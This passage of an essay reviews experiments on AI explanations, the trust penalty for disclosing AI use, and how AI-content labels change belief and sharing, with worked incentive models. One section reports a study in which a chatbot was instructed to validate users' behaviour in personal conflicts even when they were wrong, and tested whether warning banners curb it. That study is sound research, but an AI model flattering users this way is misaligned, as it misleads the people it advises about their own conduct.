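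When explanations showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Chan found that a loss of faith in the AI's accuracy did not account for the change. If the extra 8.8% who avoided the explanations would have reacted like everyone else, their avoidance changed fewer than one decision in a hundred, a fairly small harm to borrowers in this experiment. At that rate, a lender that makes a million decisions would still be denying loans to thousands of people.

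Most of the people who skipped the explanation can't have done so because of the bonus. Around half of those on flat pay must have skipped it too, since the gap between the groups was under 10 points, and they had no bonus at stake. They also had no financial reason to read it, because they would get their 50 cents whatever they decided, and Prolific workers have other paid tasks waiting. So the 45% is poor evidence that people misjudge what an explanation is worth to them, and better evidence that they won't spend much effort on an explanation that mainly benefits a stranger.

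However, they expect other people to make that effort. In a later part of the experiment, participants could pay one cent for every dollar they removed from another participant's bonus. They imposed penalties worth 13.3% of earnings on people with the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the rating. The group was therefore willing to pay to punish others for not looking, even though about half of its members had declined to look themselves. This may be why labelling laws, which mostly impose duties on somebody else, are so popular in polls.

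### Bids for an explanation

Chan's second experiment was designed to measure how much an explanation is worth to its reader when fairness is not at issue. In the plan, 1,000 people would predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, with a bonus for being right, and bid for an explanation of the AI's high-risk label.

Chan used a standard procedure to encourage participants to bid honestly. Each participant states the most they would pay for an explanation, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant buys the explanation at that price. Otherwise they don't buy it. People do best by bidding what the explanation is worth to them, because with a lower bid they might miss a good deal and with a higher one they might overpay.

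Everyone bid first without the note about the borrower's employment gap, then again after reading it. Boredom with a repeated question could therefore have caused some of the 25.6% fall in bids described earlier. But people who had a short tutorial on how the note and the explanation fitted together bid in the same order and raised their bids by 23.7%, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

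Curiosity is harder to rule out, because someone wondering about the gap might feel that the note had answered their question. Chan's design can check this because half the participants would see the explanation only after locking in their prediction, when it could no longer help them, so their bids should reflect curiosity alone. If the note lowered those bids as much as it lowered the other participants' bids, it had probably satisfied people's curiosity. If it lowered them less, the rest of the fall in the other participants' bids came from misjudging how useful the explanation was.

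We also can't tell from the percentages whether people bid too little. A participant who bids 40 cents for a useless explanation, and then 30 cents once it is worth 20, has changed their bid in the wrong direction but is still bidding too much. Chan's result is good evidence that people fail to notice when an explanation becomes more useful, but to show that they pay too little, we would need to know what the explanation is worth.

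### Bids for a label and for advice

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) designed a task that let them calculate such a figure, and found that people bid too much. The 610 participants used a simulated online shop, where a standard basket of products earned them 20 coins and a basket personalised by an AI earned them 35 (50 coins were worth a dollar). To get the personalised basket, they had to share data that might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then raise a later price by 30 coins. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

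Participants then bid for a privacy label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone without it could take the standard basket and be only 15 coins worse off than with a safe personalised one. For someone who would use the AI anyway, a known 30% chance of losing 30 coins costs 9 coins on average, so the label was worth 9 coins plus whatever they would pay to avoid the unpleasantness of a leak. People who had used the AI should therefore have bid less than people who had avoided it, but they bid more, averaging 17.7 coins against 13.6. Their average was also above the 15-coin maximum.

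This result calls for caution. Bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, so people who bid at random would average 15, which is also the highest sensible bid. Random bidding could therefore help explain why the overall average looks so reasonable, though not why AI users bid more than non-users. Erlei and colleagues also ran a version without any leak, in which AI users faced a lottery that might cost them the same 30 coins. Participants bid about as much to escape the lottery as others did to prevent a leak, so those trying to prevent a leak seem to have been paying in large part to avoid risk.

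Privacy did matter somewhat. Participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by around three coins, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. But the label worked more like insurance than like most disclosures, because it was certain to remove the danger. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that real labels are less reliable. A notice that gave only the likelihood of a leak would have left buyers to decide what to do about it.

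This difference could reconcile the Delft result with Chan's. The instructions in the shop told people what a leak would cost them and that the label would prevent it. Chan's participants had to imagine an explanation they hadn't seen and work out how it would combine with a note they had. People may pay generously for protection against a loss they can picture, but too little for information whose use they have to work out. No experiment has yet compared the two with the same participants, but most explanations of AI decisions are more like the one in Chan's experiment.

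Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, also found that explanations can raise willingness to pay, in this case for continued advice. Although the study concerns financial advice, its 449 participants ran a virtual lemonade stand. Each day they decided how many cups to make, and an advisor then suggested a number. Near the end, they stated how much they would pay to keep receiving the advice. Those whose AI advisor gave no explanation offered 1.005 coins on average, and those whose advisor gave one offered 1.774. A coin was worth two cents, so explanations added about a cent and a half to the average offer.

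That is an increase of 76.5%, but participants were paying for the advice and could not buy an explanation separately. The explanations also contained very little information. One was only that the recommendation was "based on data from lemonade stands over several years", which doesn't help anyone decide how many cups to make. The quality of the advice didn't depend on which explanation came with it, yet this sentence significantly raised what people would pay. A company selling AI advice would have good reason to add it, but a regulator could not infer from the higher price that customers understood the advice any better.

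### Whom these participants represent

The difference between the 71% who want labels and the 45% who looked at an explanation does not measure the gap between what people say and what they do, because the poll was about labels on content, the experiment was about reasons for a credit rating, and the participants were different. In the job-applicant survey, the same people answered questions about both wanting and paying, but the payments were hypothetical. The evidence suggests that stated demand exceeds what people will give up time or money for, but it does not show by how much.

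Chan's participants were ordinary internet users playing a professional's role, so it is hard to say whom they represent. A real loan officer has training and answers to a supervisor and possibly an auditor, and may want explanations for the same reason as the German cost experts. But an officer whose commission depends on the loan book has much more than a dollar to gain from avoiding an explanation. The experiment shows that a financial incentive can make people avoid explanations, but the effect in a bank could be larger or smaller. The shoppers and lemonade sellers are a better match for lay users of AI because they were deciding as customers, though with only cents at stake.

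The main loan experiment is weakest as evidence about people subject to a decision. Participants with the repayment bonus avoided explanations that could make a profitable choice uncomfortable, but a refused borrower has no such choice to protect. She may still dread reading the reasons, but learning that the AI marked her down for being a woman would give her grounds for a complaint.

A refused borrower could more easily make the mistake seen in Chan's second experiment. She often has the kind of private knowledge that the note contained. She knows that she spent the two-year gap earning a certificate, but the lender may not. She has to realise that an explanation could show that the lender misread the gap to see why it is worth requesting. Some people in her position will miss this, as Chan's participants did. Others will ask for the reasons anyway, out of anger or curiosity, and learn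 only afterwards that they can use them.

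## Experiments in which admitting AI use lowers trust

People see an AI-use label whether or not they want it, whereas they have to ask for an explanation. Researchers can measure a label's effect by showing everyone the same work but only some people the label. Many have found a trust penalty, which is a drop in trust or acceptance when AI use is disclosed.

### Thirteen experiments

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested whether admitting AI use makes people trust someone less. Across 13 experiments, participants judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds, among others. In every experiment, those who admitted using AI earned less trust than those who didn't mention it.

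In one experiment, students learned that their professor had graded a test with AI, learned that a teaching assistant had helped, or heard nothing about the method. They trusted the professor least in the AI version, according to Glessmer (2025), who summarises the paper on a teaching blog. A professor who hands grading to an assistant also saves effort, so delegation alone can't explain the result. The university's press release, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), reports that students' trust fell by 16%, investors' trust in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20%.

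Accounts of the paper differ on the number of participants. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) gives more than 3,000. Schilke and Reimann's own summary, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less, research finds* (University of Arizona, 2025), gives more than 5,000, which is probably more accurate.

Softer wording didn't remove the penalty. Trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann tested statements that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell when disclosure was mandatory rather than voluntary. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Frequent use of AI made no detectable difference to the penalty, according to EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, another summary by the two researchers, so even people who often use AI apparently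 trust others less for using it.

Trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use. Schilke and Reimann therefore suggest that disclosing it may be better. However, someone who stays silent and is not found out keeps the most trust, so whether this advice holds depends on how likely exposure is.

### Typicality, commitment and authenticity

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving properly for their role. Their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into typicality (whether the behaviour is normal for the job), commitment (whether the person is making an effort) and authenticity (whether the work sincerely reflects their own judgement). They propose that AI use first strikes people as unusual, which then makes them question the person's commitment and authenticity.

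They began by asking 130 Americans about an acquaintance in human resources who had started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of these, 54 had no concerns. The other 76 explained theirs, and their answers fitted the three categories well, but the questions strongly suggested the answers. When asked how her behaviour might depart from "common practice", people replied that it wasn't common practice. Another question defined moral legitimacy partly as being "sincere", and people complained of insincerity. The exercise shows that people can make sense of these objections, but not how often they would raise them unprompted.

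Schilke and Reimann then ran an experiment in which 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was about 15% lower in the first group (2.38 versus 2.81). With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly double the one measured, although a replication found the same pattern.

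Participants who knew about ChatGPT also rated the director as less typical, committed and authentic, and the statistics fit the proposed order. However, Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that they measured these judgements without changing them one at a time, so they can't show that one leads to another. Participants who came to dislike the director may have rated him lower on everything.

Under the theory, the process starts with surprise at something unusual, so the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Researchers can test this prediction.

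### A small average with large differences

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*, combines 440 results from 76,142 participants. The studies were published between 2002 and 2023, and nearly all compared responses to AI with responses to a human, so they cover much more than admissions of AI use.

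On average, people responded to AI less favourably by 0.21 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −0.21), which is a small difference. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had dealt with AI would be the less favourable about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The average is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14, but it does not reliably predict the effect in any particular case. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new comparison would fall, runs from −1.20 (strong rejection of the AI) to 0.78 (a clear preference for it). If the effects follow a bell curve, as assumed in the statistical model, about a third of new comparisons would favour AI. A regulator would therefore have to test a label on hospital letters to know its effect there.

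Responses were most negative towards robots, at −0.83, compared with −0.24 for algorithms. Largely autonomous AI averaged −0.28, while AI with limited autonomy averaged −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Responses have also become less negative, from −0.42 in 2015–2019 to −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the later period, judgements of AI's competence and performance no longer showed a penalty, although people's feelings about it remained somewhat negative.

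This trend is consistent with Schilke and Reimann's prediction, but their experiments, though recent, all found a penalty. The most likely reason is that these experiments measured trust in the person who used AI, while most of the older ones measured responses to the AI itself. People can come to see AI as competent and still think less of a colleague who relies on it.

Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that the effects shrink as studies become more realistic. Their data support this only weakly, since the 21 results from field settings averaged −0.25, with a wide margin of error.

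### Sales calls and advertisements

The best-known field experiment, and one of the oldest, is *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), in which Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to the publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Customers also became curt, and the calls were shorter.

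Disclosing the chatbot later in the call hurt sales less. That suits the seller, but customers then find out only after hearing much of the pitch. Sales also fell less among customers with prior experience of AI, which few people had in 2019.

A later field experiment, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect. A truck-sharing platform's chatbot called 11,000 drivers, and announcing at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced the chance of a response by around 11%. The difference may be due to the setting rather than greater familiarity with AI, because drivers have more reason to listen to a call about work than customers have to listen to a sales pitch. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech improved responses even when it disclosed what it was. A company could therefore obey a disclosure rule and offset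 the effect by making its chatbot sound more human.

In some experiments, disclosure does not lower trust. Schanke, Burtch and Ray had people play an investment game with a voice-based AI partner and found no evidence that disclosure affected trust.

Evidence from advertising is mixed as well. *Is that your best effort?*, by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice (*Journal of Business Research*, June 2026), is widely quoted for its finding that disclosing AI use lowers an advertisement's click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes the paper as eight studies that use experiments and data from Meta, the owner of Facebook, but doesn't give the starting click-through rate. A drop of 2.23 points would remove about three-quarters of the clicks if that rate were 3%, and fewer than a tenth if it were 25%.

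Koli Patil and Rice found that disclosing AI use made an advertisement seem low-effort and the product seem poor. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the advertisement emphasised machine-driven efficiency. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) found that disclosures on TikTok reduced engagement, partly because viewers thought the creator had made less effort. The drop was smaller when there were signs of greater effort.

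However, the research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video advertisements and found no decline on any performance measure, according to TV Technology's *Study*. The researchers limit this conclusion to well-made advertisements. In *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, clearly explaining what AI had contributed improved attitudes to an advertisement by making its creation seem more credible. The benefit was greater when the advertisement also signalled compliance with regulations. This is in tension with Schilke and Reimann's finding that disclosure lowers trust even when it is mandatory, although a rule might help a brand more than it helps a professor.

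### How much to tell a news reader

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers respond better to a more detailed disclosure. They used ChatGPT to produce short articles on politics and lifestyle, some barely altered from a real news story and others largely rewritten. Every participant first read four articles with no disclosure, then eight more with either a one-line notice or a detailed one. The detailed notice listed the stages at which AI had helped, said that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

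Participants rated each article for fairness, accuracy and lack of bias, and could spend a token to see its source. After every four articles, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
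| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the detailed notice lowered trust, and only for lifestyle articles. It also seemed to make people less likely to subscribe, most clearly when AI had done most of the writing. Yet 22 of the 34 participants in the analysis said they preferred the detailed version. People who say they want transparency can therefore mean it, even when the information makes them less likely to buy.

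The one-line notice may have preserved trust because it told readers very little. For lightly edited articles, it said only that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process", and one participant doubted that their mother would understand it. Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour short notices, but if a notice preserves trust only because readers don't understand it, it is a poor model for a law. Fifteen participants proposed a short notice with a link to the details, which would let readers decide how much they want to know.

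The study is too small to be conclusive. The session without disclosure always came first, so boredom with a third batch of articles could explain some of the lost subscriptions. Prajod and colleagues also excluded six of their 40 recruits for not noticing or reading the disclosure in at least one session, even though the instructions told them to read it. Ordinary readers, who get no such instructions, would probably miss it more often.

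### Prejudice or fair inference

The trust penalty is a mistake only if a person who admits using AI deserves as much trust as before. Keeping the work identical doesn't settle this, because people also use the work to judge things they can't see. The warehouse staff read the same dismissal letter, but they may have taken it as a sign of how carefully the director had considered the decision. A considerate letter is weaker evidence of careful thought if a machine can write it in seconds, so it is reasonable to trust its sender less.

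The advertising results fit this account. Effort is much of what people pay for in handmade goods, so an inference about effort would be stronger for those goods, while a general dislike of AI would not obviously be. One of Prajod's participants made a judgement about value for money, seeing no reason to subscribe to an outlet that made most of its articles with AI, since "I can just get the news myself."

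People might also infer that nobody will take responsibility for mistakes. If so, an assurance that a human reviewed the work should help, but in Schilke and Reimann's experiments it did not remove the penalty. Participants may have disbelieved the assurance, which is easy to write. Researchers could test the accountability explanation by having the professor promise to regrade any disputed test by hand. If students still trusted the professor less than one who had used a human assistant, a lack of accountability would be a less likely explanation.

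Other evidence suggests prejudice. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.23 in experiments that presented AI as performing as well as a human, compared with −0.53 when it performed worse and −0.11 when it performed better. People therefore do respond to performance, but they respond less favourably to AI even when it performs as well as a human. Luo's customers likewise rejected a chatbot that sold as well as proficient workers, which the researchers attribute to a subjective perception of machines. However, a chatbot that sells well doesn't necessarily serve customers well, and some of those who refused may have avoided a financial product they didn't need.

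Glessmer reports that Schilke and Reimann also found that people trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI doing the same task alone. People seem to be judging the person's conduct, perhaps because they think people should do their jobs themselves. Doubts about the AI's accuracy can't easily explain the difference, because they apply in both cases.

A vague label can also make a reasonable inference unfair. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to evaluate research abstracts. Participants could not reliably tell which abstracts a language model had written, but their beliefs about this affected their ratings. They rated abstracts written entirely by the model lowest and human abstracts edited by the model highest. Some participants knew the true authorship, so these ratings partly reflect attitudes to AI. Still,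 a reader who marks down everything labelled "AI used" would penalise the best-rated abstracts along with the worst.

The trust penalty for admitting AI use is probably fairest when the work is supposed to show personal care, as with a dismissal letter, and least fair for a scripted service that a machine performs as well as a person. Someone who takes "AI used" to mean "bad" may reject good work because of an accurate label, even though more information can't harm an ideal reasoner on average.

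### The incentive to say nothing

Whether or not the penalty is fair, it gives AI users a reason to stay silent. Suppose that admitting AI use costs a firm $D$ in lost business, exposure by someone else costs a larger amount $E$, and the chance of exposure is $q$. Silence costs $qE$ on average, so the firm does better by saying nothing whenever

$$q<\frac{D}{E}$$

If a firm loses twice as much trust when its AI use is exposed as when it admits it, staying silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. For many firms, the chance is probably far lower. Dibia cites experiments in which people identified AI-written text only 50–52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

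Many publishers do seem to use AI without disclosing it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 200 newspaper articles that detection software had flagged as wholly or partly AI-written, and only seven disclosed AI use. Dibia also describes a study of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction, in which books with substantial AI text reached high sales ranks and none of them disclosed it. Detection software makes mistakes, but it would have to be wrong about nearly all of the flagged works for disclosure to be the norm.

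Economists have a classic argument that firms should not be able to hide unwelcome facts for long by staying silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces it to two papers from 1981. If customers dislike AI, firms that don't use it will say so, and customers will then assume that any silent firm does use it. The argument depends on firms being able to prove what they say, as a seller can with audited accounts, but a newspaper can't easily prove that no reporter used a chatbot. It also depends on customers drawing the right conclusion from a missing statement, a kind of reasoning that people often get wrong. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) adds that AI developers can choose which test results to publish, so even firms that disclose something may leave out the worst results.

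A legal duty to disclose changes the calculation only if someone enforces it. With a fine of $F$ for concealment, silence is the better choice whenever $q(E+F)<D$, where $D$ is the loss from admitting AI use, $E$ is the loss from being exposed, and $q$ is the chance of exposure. If $D$ is 10, $E$ is 20 and $q$ is 5%, the average loss from silence without a fine is only 1, and the fine would have to exceed 180 to make admission the better choice. If the chance of exposure rose to 25%, a fine just over 20 would be enough. Schilke and Reimann warn that an unenforced mandate mainly burdens those who comply, because they lose trust while their less honest competitors avoid that loss.

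Online platforms may not want to strictly enforce a rule that creators disclose AI use. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that has such a rule and chooses the penalty for concealment. A heavy penalty can drive away creators whose AI content is valuable to the platform, so the platform may prefer a moderate penalty or none, and some creators continue to conceal their AI use.

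Disclosure becomes more attractive when the audience already suspects AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) notes that readers speculated about who had written research abstracts that lacked a disclosure, while a disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. As AI use spreads, more audiences may become suspicious. Human writers would then lose trust too, so they would have a reason to want a credible way to show that they had not used AI.

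## Experiments on whether AI labels change what people believe

People often trust someone less after that person admits using AI, but legislators who require labels on pictures and posts mainly hope the labels will change what people believe. For example, they want someone who learns that AI made a picture of an explosion to stop believing that the explosion happened.

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how content was made, while a harm label warns that it may mislead. A process label would apply to an AI illustration in a true news story, even though it misleads no one. It would not apply to a genuine photograph of an old war that misleads people because it accompanies a false claim about a new one.

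### Process labels and harm labels

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

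In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. Both effects are small, similar to the average penalty of 0.21 in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues.

The second experiment tested the two messages separately and together. The reported averages imply that a notice that the image was AI-generated lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations on its own, and a warning that the image "could mislead people" lowered it by about 0.21. Together they lowered it by 0.34, less than the sum of the two. Participants apparently took the AI notice as a warning too, and they rated it as more helpful than the explicit warning for judging whether the post was true. But every image in these experiments was misleading, so the results don't show whether people would have doubted a true post just as much.

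The process label, "AI-Generated", had little effect on sharing. It lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The three labels in the first experiment that didn't mention AI did reduce willingness to share. People share posts for many reasons besides believing them. Someone may share an AI picture because it is a funny or impressive fake, but sharing something marked "False" is more embarrassing.

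Other experiments have found that AI labels inform people without changing what they do. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels made people more likely to think that AI had made the content, but did not significantly change how they expected to like, comment or share. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a study of only 105 people, more detailed labels seemed more transparent but also left engagement unchanged. However, the TikTok disclosures that Carney and colleagues studied did reduce engagement, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites another study with the same result. If labels usually don't change sharing, platforms lose little by adopting them, but regulators can't rely on them to stop fakes from spreading.

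### Believing the label and still being persuaded

People can also accept a label and still be influenced by the content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write messages on four policy questions, including whether colleges should pay student athletes. They corrected any factual errors, then showed each of 1,601 Americans one message. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no authorship label.

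On average, the messages moved people's support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label had no detectable effect on this shift, how accurate the message seemed or whether people would share it. More than nine in ten participants who saw an authorship label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Without a label, only 31% thought AI was the author. The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced the shift by at most about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total.

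Readers were not necessarily wrong to respond this way, because the messages used evidence and logical argument, and the quality of an argument does not depend on who wrote it. The label also called the AI an "expert", which may have offset some distrust. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that a label might matter more for a message that depends on its author's honesty, such as a made-up personal story.

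*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) partly supports this result with a better sample. It used a probability sample of British adults, whereas most such experiments use volunteers from online panels. Labelling an article as AI-generated again did not change support for the policy it discussed. Unlike in the American experiment, the label made the article seem less accurate and less interesting.

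A warning about flattery gives people a much stronger reason to discount what they read. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", a third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

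The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings about flattery lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and made people somewhat less likely to want to use it again. But the warnings had little effect on how sure participants were that they had been in the right, or on how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The evidence that the warnings left the chatbot's influence intact is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to treat a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The two flattery warnings don't meet that standard for participants' belief that they were in the right. The estimated improvements were 0.08 and 0.09, but the true ones could be as large as 0.19 and 0.20. By comparison, the fall in the chatbot's perceived objectivity,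 which counted as a real change of opinion, was only 0.11. The clearest evidence that a warning changed opinions of the chatbot but not its influence comes from people who saw the longest warning. Their moral trust in the chatbot fell, but the data rule out all but a very small improvement in their willingness to make amends.

If warnings about flattery fail, one reason may be that they are hard to use. A user who learns that a chatbot may agree with anyone still doesn't know what an honest adviser would have said about their quarrel. They would have to imagine that advice, and people often get this kind of hypothetical reasoning wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the warnings did not make users feel less understood or cared for, and flattery may influence users through those feelings.

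### Labels on true posts

A useful label would make people doubt false posts more than true ones. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged 12 posts with true claims and 12 with false ones, and half of each set had AI-generated images while the other half had human-made ones. One group saw no labels, and another saw an accurate label on every AI image.

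The labels lowered belief in false claims with AI images, as intended, but they also lowered belief in true claims with AI images and raised belief in false claims with human-made images. Participants seem to have taken a label to mean that a claim was false and the lack of one to mean that it was true, although AI images in this set of posts were no more likely than photographs to accompany a false claim. Even so, 76% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. They may have valued knowing where an image came from, or they may not have noticed that the labels sometimes misled them.

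Some of the drop in belief in true claims is reasonable. A photograph is evidence that something happened, while an AI image of the same event is not, so a reader who learns that the image is artificial has less reason to believe the caption. The increased belief in false claims with real photographs is harder to defend, and missing labels can't explain it, because this group saw a label on every AI image.

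AI labels have repeatedly made people less likely to believe true content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels reduced belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants found the same for headlines, whether a person or AI had written them. Those participants did not think "AI-generated" meant "false", and a "false" label had about three times the effect. They rated the labeled headlines lower because they assumed AI had written them with no human supervision. A label that stated how much AI had contributed might therefore do less damage to accurate work.

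In an experiment in China in spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight health posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Half the posts were false, and a red notice of AI authorship appeared on posts at random. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised that of false ones. The researchers suggest that Chinese readers regard machines as objective, which makes confident falsehoods more believable, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which makes good science writing less believable.

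A simpler possible explanation is that the notice merely made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that people already found fairly credible and false posts that they found fairly implausible, so this uncertainty would move both ratings towards the middle and produce the same pattern. The finding needs replication before anyone bases a policy on it, because the study used only four false posts on two health topics, and the American and European image experiments had the opposite result for false claims.

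### The implied authenticity effect

When platforms label only some AI content, people may become more likely to believe that unlabelled content is genuine. This is called the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured it with 877 German Instagram users. Each user saw 12 posts, six real photographs and six AI fakes, and judged whether the event shown had taken place. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six fakes were labelled.

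An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a fake by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations, on a scale from 0 (definitely not real) to 1 (definitely real). People already doubted most of the fakes, so belief fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.18. A label headed "Misleading", whose text also mentioned AI, had almost exactly the same effect. Adding a warning of harm to the message about how the content was made therefore did not help here, although it had in Wittenberg's second experiment.

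Seeing labels also raised belief in the unlabelled posts by 0.019, about a fifth as much as a label lowered belief in a fake. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare this with earlier fact-checking research, in which warnings on some false headlines made unmarked headlines more believable. That increase was about a third the size of the drop in belief in the headlines with warnings, and marking true headlines as "Verified" countered it.

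People are partly right to believe unlabelled posts more. In the German experiment, half of all posts were fake, but only three of the nine unlabelled posts were. Someone who knew only these proportions should have raised the chance that an unlabelled post was real from one half to two thirds. Participants didn't know the proportions and could also judge the images by eye, but their belief in unlabelled posts rose very little by comparison, so if anything they gave too little weight to a missing label. Believing an unlabelled post more is still harmful when the post is fake.

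### How many unlabelled fakes cancel a label

The German figures give a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform must label to do more good than harm. If it labels $L$ fakes and misses $U$, total belief in fakes falls when

$$0.091\,L>0.019\,U$$

The two sides are equal when $U/L$ is 0.091/0.019, or about 4.8, so just under five unlabelled fakes cancel the benefit of one labelled fake. The platform therefore has to label more than about 17% of its fakes to reduce belief in them overall. By this measure, labelling a third of them would clearly reduce belief, while labelling a tenth would increase it.

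These thresholds depend heavily on the size of the side effect, which is uncertain. The 0.019 figure is an average over all unlabelled posts. Pawelczyk and colleagues estimated 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled fakes, though the estimate for fakes was not distinguishable from zero.

| Assumption | Unlabelled fakes that cancel one label | Share of fakes the platform must label |
|---|---|---|
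| Side effect of 0.019, the average for all unlabelled posts | 4.8 | 17% |
| Side effect of 0.011, the estimate for fakes alone | 8.3 | 11% |
| Side effect of 0.031, the top of the confidence interval for all unlabelled posts | 2.9 | 25% |
| Side effect of 0.019, but people notice labels a quarter as often | 1.2 | 46% |

The last row assumes that the direct benefit of each label falls to a quarter while the side effect stays at full strength. People scrolling through a real feed miss many labels, and a label they miss has no direct benefit. But they need to notice only a few labels to learn that the platform uses them, and they may then trust everything that seems to have none.

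The calculation also treats the side effect as the same at every level of coverage, but the experiment tested only one level, with half the fakes labelled. The more fakes a platform labels, the more reason people have to trust unlabelled content, so the few unlabelled fakes could become more convincing. On a platform with very few labels, people might draw no conclusion from a missing one, in which case coverage below 17% may be useless but not harmful.

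Another assumption is that every fake does equal damage and reaches the same number of people. But a propagandist has more reason to avoid a label than someone who posts AI pictures of cats, so a platform could label 90% of its AI images and still miss most of the harmful ones.

Finally, the calculation counts only fakes. If belief rises by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled fakes, one real photograph offsets about two unlabelled fakes, and labels could improve people's judgement overall even when few fakes are labelled. But labels also reduce belief in true stories with AI illustrations, and some real photographs accompany false claims.

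The effect may also not occur everywhere. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found it in a much larger sample, but *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found a total effect near zero. Its analysis suggests that labels made unlabelled fakes seem more authentic but also made people more suspicious of images in general, and that these effects roughly cancelled out. Labels in that study also changed people's views of who had made an image without changing whether they thought it was true. Most other image experiments have found that labels reduce belief, so this result may be due to the particular images or the wording of the questions.

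### From mock feeds to real ones

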